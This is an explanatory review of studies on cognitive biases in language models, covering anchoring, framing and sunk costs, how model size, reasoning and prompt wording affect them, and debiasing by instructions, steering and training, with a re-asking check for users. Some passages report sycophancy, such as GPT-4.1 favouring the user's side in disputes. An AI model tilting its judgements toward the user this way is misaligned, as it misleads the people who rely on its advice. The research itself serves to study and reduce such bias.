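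The seven Qwen2.5 models give the cleanest evidence on size because they come from one developer and one generation. The biased share fell from 57% for the smallest model to 39% at 7 billion parameters and 31% at 32 billion, but was still 31% at 72 billion. On the anchoring questions, it stayed near 44% up to 3 billion parameters, then fell to 24% at 72 billion.

These percentages are the share of biased answers to prompts that contained the device, with no matching prompts that left it out for comparison. A small model that picks options haphazardly will therefore look biased, and some of larger models' better results may come from better comprehension.

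The same study tested each scenario at five levels of prompt detail. The fuller prompts listed subtasks, asked for an objective and accurate answer, or added background facts. The share of biased answers fell from 39% with the least detailed prompts to about 35% with the most detailed. For framing, it fell from 53% to 45%, but for anchoring it fell only from 39% to between 35% and 38%.

Giving a model facts relevant to the choice may reduce its susceptibility more than making the request longer. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much more often models chose a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains instead of losses. Without extra information, the gap was 62 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. With four cards of information, those gaps fell to 4 and 32 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap, however, fell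 from 60 points to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four.

Where the gap between the two wordings nearly closed, the model chose the safe option at least 90% of the time under both. As with many of the sunk-cost cases, the choice may have become too easy to reveal any influence.

### More reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, from October 2026, compares reasoning models with closely matched models that answer directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version can't turn it off, so the study compares them with sibling models. The 30 management scenarios cover six biases, including anchoring, gain/loss framing and escalation of commitment. The score is

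bias magnitude = |average answer with the device − average answer without it| ÷ (number of options − 1)

The reasoning version was no less biased than the non-reasoning version in any of the four families. GPT-5.1 scored 0.30 with reasoning and 0.24 without it, and the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs differed by less. The average difference across families was 0.031, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Chance could explain that difference, so the results don't establish that reasoning makes these biases worse, but they give no reason to expect it to reduce them.

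The study also asked for reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but the models often didn't reason in proportion. Claude used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average at the three higher limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. Only Claude's reasoning clearly grew with the limit, but its bias magnitude didn't fall. These results don't show what 8,000 tokens of reasoning would do, because no model averaged close to that many.

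Other studies found that reasoning models were swayed less. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A model can solve the gambles used by Ge and colleagues by calculation and the question about the two surgeons by subtraction, but there is no comparable calculation for deciding how much a manager should spend on promotion.

The scores in *The Bias is in the Details* fit this explanation. They allow a comparison between ordinary and reasoning models of the same size:

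| Model | Biased answers: framing | Biased answers: anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 40% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 14% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 30% | 35% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 28% | 38% |

The Qwen reasoning models did much better on framing, but the gains on anchoring were small or absent.

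The measures also differ, because *The Bias is in the Details* counts only answers that lean the way people's do, while the magnitude score counts movement in either direction. Suppose the device moves people's answers from 5 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but moves a model's from 5 to 2. The model is resistant by the first measure but scores 0.3 on the second. The reversed gain/loss effects in the October study count fully towards its magnitude score. Across all six biases, Claude's and GPT-5.1's average answers moved slightly further from the human direction as the models reasoned more. A reasoning model can therefore avoid the human error and still be sensitive to the wording.

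Some comparisons also mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found the least anchoring in reasoning models, but compared them with different and mostly smaller models. Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations give stronger evidence that reasoning helps, because the reasoning model QwQ resisted high opening offers better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. Its advantage may come more from bargaining over several rounds than from judging what an item is worth. Reasoning helped o1 resist the tactic only after a warning.

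Reasoning is therefore worth using when the prompt contains the information the model needs to work out the answer. For open-ended estimates and budget decisions, the case for it is weak. None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, which may use their reasoning differently.

### Restating the anchor and asking for several estimates

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also tested a one-line instruction telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The effect of anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of its original size. If the instruction did nothing, all five questions would move in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The study's main test gave a similar result (*p* = .057), just short of the usual threshold for significance.

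The version without an anchor didn't include the instruction, so restating numbers might have shifted the answers for some other reason. Adding the same instruction to both versions would rule that out. The instruction takes almost no effort to try, but it probably won't remove much of the anchor's effect.

Another idea is to average several estimates. Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a local birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average was 1.925%, close to the 2% the model gave when asked for a single estimate.

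Averaging five estimates helps when their errors differ and partly cancel. But the model writes all five in one answer, with the same anchor and its earlier estimates in view. If the anchor raises every estimate by $40, it raises the average by $40 too. That may be why the method didn't help every model. It greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's response to random anchors but increased gpt-oss-120b's.

In Jhang's test, models read that an event had happened and then gave its probability, which should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 10 percentage points further from 100%. This harmful effect was the only one that clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance. The same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer to 100%.

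In a follow-up, the request for weights mattered more than the averaging. Models estimated the same result from either success rates or failure rates, and asking for weights widened the gap between the two answers by 3.9 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed the gap by less than 0.1. Asking for a short step-by-step calculation instead of weights brought errors close to the minimum, which again suggests that reasoning helps on problems that involve calculation.

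### Why an instruction can overcorrect

Telling a model to be rational does little to make it less susceptible. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) told a model in a forecasting task that it was a sophisticated rational investor, but the model still overreacted to recent changes. Warning it about this specific error reduced the overreaction but didn't eliminate it. Similarly, the models Lou and Sun tested kept following a hint after being told to ignore it.

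Correcting for a device is difficult because the model has to know how large the effect was:

corrected answer = answer without the device + effect of the device − the model's correction

Suppose a model would value a bicycle at $400, but a $600 anchor raises its estimate to $440. If a warning about the anchor leads it to subtract $70, its estimate falls to $370, $30 below what it would have been without the anchor. The warning gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size, and the model doesn't have the $400 estimate to compare against.

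In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B favour the user in 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over dirty dishes. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts, and the researchers changed only which side was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but it favoured the other side when told not to be biased in the user's favour. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user under every instruction.

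They also gave the models yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt omitted race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the average distance between its answers and these blind answers from 3.85 to 4.64 in log odds. Asking what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the distance to 9.24. These instructions did somewhat reduce the average favouritism between groups, so a model can look fairer overall while its individual decisions move further from the blind ones.

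*CogBias* found that instructions meant to reduce a set of biases, including anchoring and sunk costs, instead made models match their own answers to the control prompts 4.4% less often.

### Changing the model

Developers can also intervene inside the model. *CogBias* did this by steering, which means changing the internal values while the model runs:

new values = old values − strength × pattern associated with bias

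This reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, and by about 28% for the group that includes anchoring and sunk costs. For that group, it also lowered the average score on 25 tests of other abilities, by less than 1 percentage point for Llama 3.3 70B but by 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B, a large loss for a modest reduction in bias.

Random patterns reduced bias almost as much, so part of the benefit may come from disrupting the model, which makes it respond less to everything in the prompt, including the anchor. The researchers also tried 93 settings for each model (31 strengths at each of three layers) and reported those with the best trade-offs. Selecting settings this way tends to overstate the benefit unless tests on new questions confirm it.

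*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found less harm from steering against the influence of misleading cues. Accuracy on the same questions without the cue stayed between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% after an equally strong random change. The reduction in bias was modest in this study too.

Training can change a model's behaviour more lastingly. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to make decisions that follow from their own probabilities. For each case, they first showed the model only the evidence and averaged five estimates of the probability of an event. They then presented the same evidence with the costs of each mistake. The model should act if

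probability of the event ≥ cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

In one case, a college can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support when the probability of dropping out is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. If the model had estimated a 30% chance of dropping out, the training answer would repeat that estimate and choose support. The training answers never used the student's actual outcome, so the training teaches a model to act consistently with its estimate even when the estimate is poor.

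The researchers presented each decision in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet and a choice between a sure and an uncertain payment, so that what the models learned wouldn't depend on one wording. Before training, the decision in a quarter to half of the models' direct answers contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also changed the probability the models stated, even though the evidence was the same.

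Training reduced both problems, and the gains carried over well to new subjects. In five of the six models trained to give short answers, the share of inconsistent decisions was at most 3 percentage points higher on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones.

Models did worse on new wordings. When training left out a whole type of wording, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of decisions on that type were inconsistent, which was still better than before training. Models trained to write out the calculation made fewer errors overall, and the three strongest had error rates under 2% on familiar wordings. But on types of wording missing from training, three of the six did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step. They had partly learned the calculation for particular kinds of prompt instead of a general rule.

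Yamin and colleagues also replaced a necessary cost with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When asked for a direct answer before training, models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, they did so in 85% to nearly 100%. This is closer to what an assistant needs when a prompt contains an irrelevant price.

The method hasn't been tried on anchors, decoys or sunk costs. If the evidence already contained an anchor, that anchor could bias the model's first probability estimate, and training would teach the model to preserve the error. For sunk costs, the model should first estimate the project's chance of success without seeing past spending, then be trained to keep that estimate when the spending is mentioned.

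### A check that users can run

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving out the detail they suspect is influencing the answer. Asking the model to ignore that detail in the same conversation is not enough. Christian and Mazor gave models a rewritten case without race or gender in the same conversation as the original, and told them to consider only the rewritten one. This moved GPT-4.1's answers further from the ones it gave when race and gender were never mentioned.

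Only the suspect detail should change:

| What might be swaying the model | Leave out | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| An asking price or a crossed-out price | That price | The item's description, its condition and recent sales of similar items |
| A decoy | The clearly worse option | The other options, in the same order |
| Past spending | The amount already spent | What remains to be done, its cost and its likely benefit |

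The user should also turn off the assistant's memory of earlier chats. Web search can invalidate the check too, since a shopping assistant may find the asking price on its own.

One answer to each version of the prompt isn't enough, because a model that is evenly split between two options, whatever the prompt mentions, will give different answers to the two versions half the time. Five new conversations per version are much more reliable. An evenly split model would choose one option all five times for one version and the other option all five times for the other in only about 1 in 500 such checks. For estimates, the user can compare the median answer to each version.

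If a model's answers consistently differ with and without a detail, the detail affected the answer, but the answer with it isn't necessarily wrong. The user has to decide whether the detail carries real information. If it is a decoy or money that can't be recovered, the answer without it is usually the better guide. If it is an asking price, the answer without it gives an estimate to compare with that price.

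Matching answers don't prove that the advice is good. The model may have ignored the old price but still favoured the first product on the list, or it may have made the same mistake both times. The detail could also have influenced the model too weakly to change its choice.

Users are better off comparing the answers than asking the model which one to trust. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 verdicts from a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.
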